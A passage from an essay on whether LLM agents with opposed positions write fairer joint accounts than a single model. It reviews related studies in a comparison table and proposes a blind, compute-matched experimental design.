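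According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the political theorist Volpe goes further and argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Volpe reads Habermas as never having held that discussion should aim at agreement. Tessler and Bakker's team anticipated part of this criticism. They point out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of continuing disagreement. A joint account should probably aim for that kind of endorsement, provided someone else checks the facts.

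### The comparison nobody has published

To find out whether AI agents with opposed positions write better accounts, as politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors do, an experimenter would have them write one, and have a single model write another from the same sources at the same cost. Readers would then judge both without knowing which was which. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest ones each lack something important:

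| | Opposed positions | Compared with | Who judged the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsLens | Yes | The same system without one agent | Formulas and a model |
| AutoJourn | Yes, in separate summaries | The two summaries placed one after the other | A writing checker |
| Climate assessment | No | Its own AI draft | The scientists who wrote it |
| Habermas Machine | Yes, held by people | Human mediators | Participants and outside raters |
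| Tree-of-Debate | Yes | Simpler methods, not at equal cost | Five researchers |
| Ri and colleagues' summaries | No | The best of nine summaries by one model | People and automatic measures |

A proper comparison would need some questions where the evidence favours one side and some where it is evenly divided. Otherwise, a system that always gave each side half the space could score well. The accounts should also be about equally long, because longer texts have more room for reasons and people tend to rate them higher. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, although people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Supporters of each side could judge whether the account states their view properly, while specialists check the facts and look for omissions. Other readers could estimate from the account how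 much of the evidence supports each side. These groups might well prefer different accounts, so the experimenter should report their judgements separately.

Ri and colleagues come closest to matching the amount of computation used with and without debate. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of political articles and asked for a summary of one side's view. In the debate condition, three copies of the model revised their summaries over three rounds after reading one another's. In the other condition, a single copy wrote nine summaries and a different model, Qwen2.5 14B, picked the best. Both methods produce nine texts, but debate also requires the copies to read each other's summaries, and the second method requires computation for scoring.

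Picking the best of nine summaries gave better coverage and faithfulness than debate, which was only marginally better than a single attempt. The model that picked the best summary used much the same criteria as one of the automatic measures of the results, which may have favored this method, but human raters also preferred it. The debating agents had no opposing positions and each summary gave only one side, so agents with opposing positions might still do better at finding what a two-sided account leaves out. But the result means that a fair comparison has to let the single model write several drafts and keep the best one.

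The same money might also buy a stronger model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a larger single model in its comparison for this reason. It cites earlier tests in which every arrangement of agents running on an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. Those tests used questions with known answers, and the result may not hold for writing, since a stronger model can still leave out one side's best evidence, as Gemini did with the Atlantic measurements.
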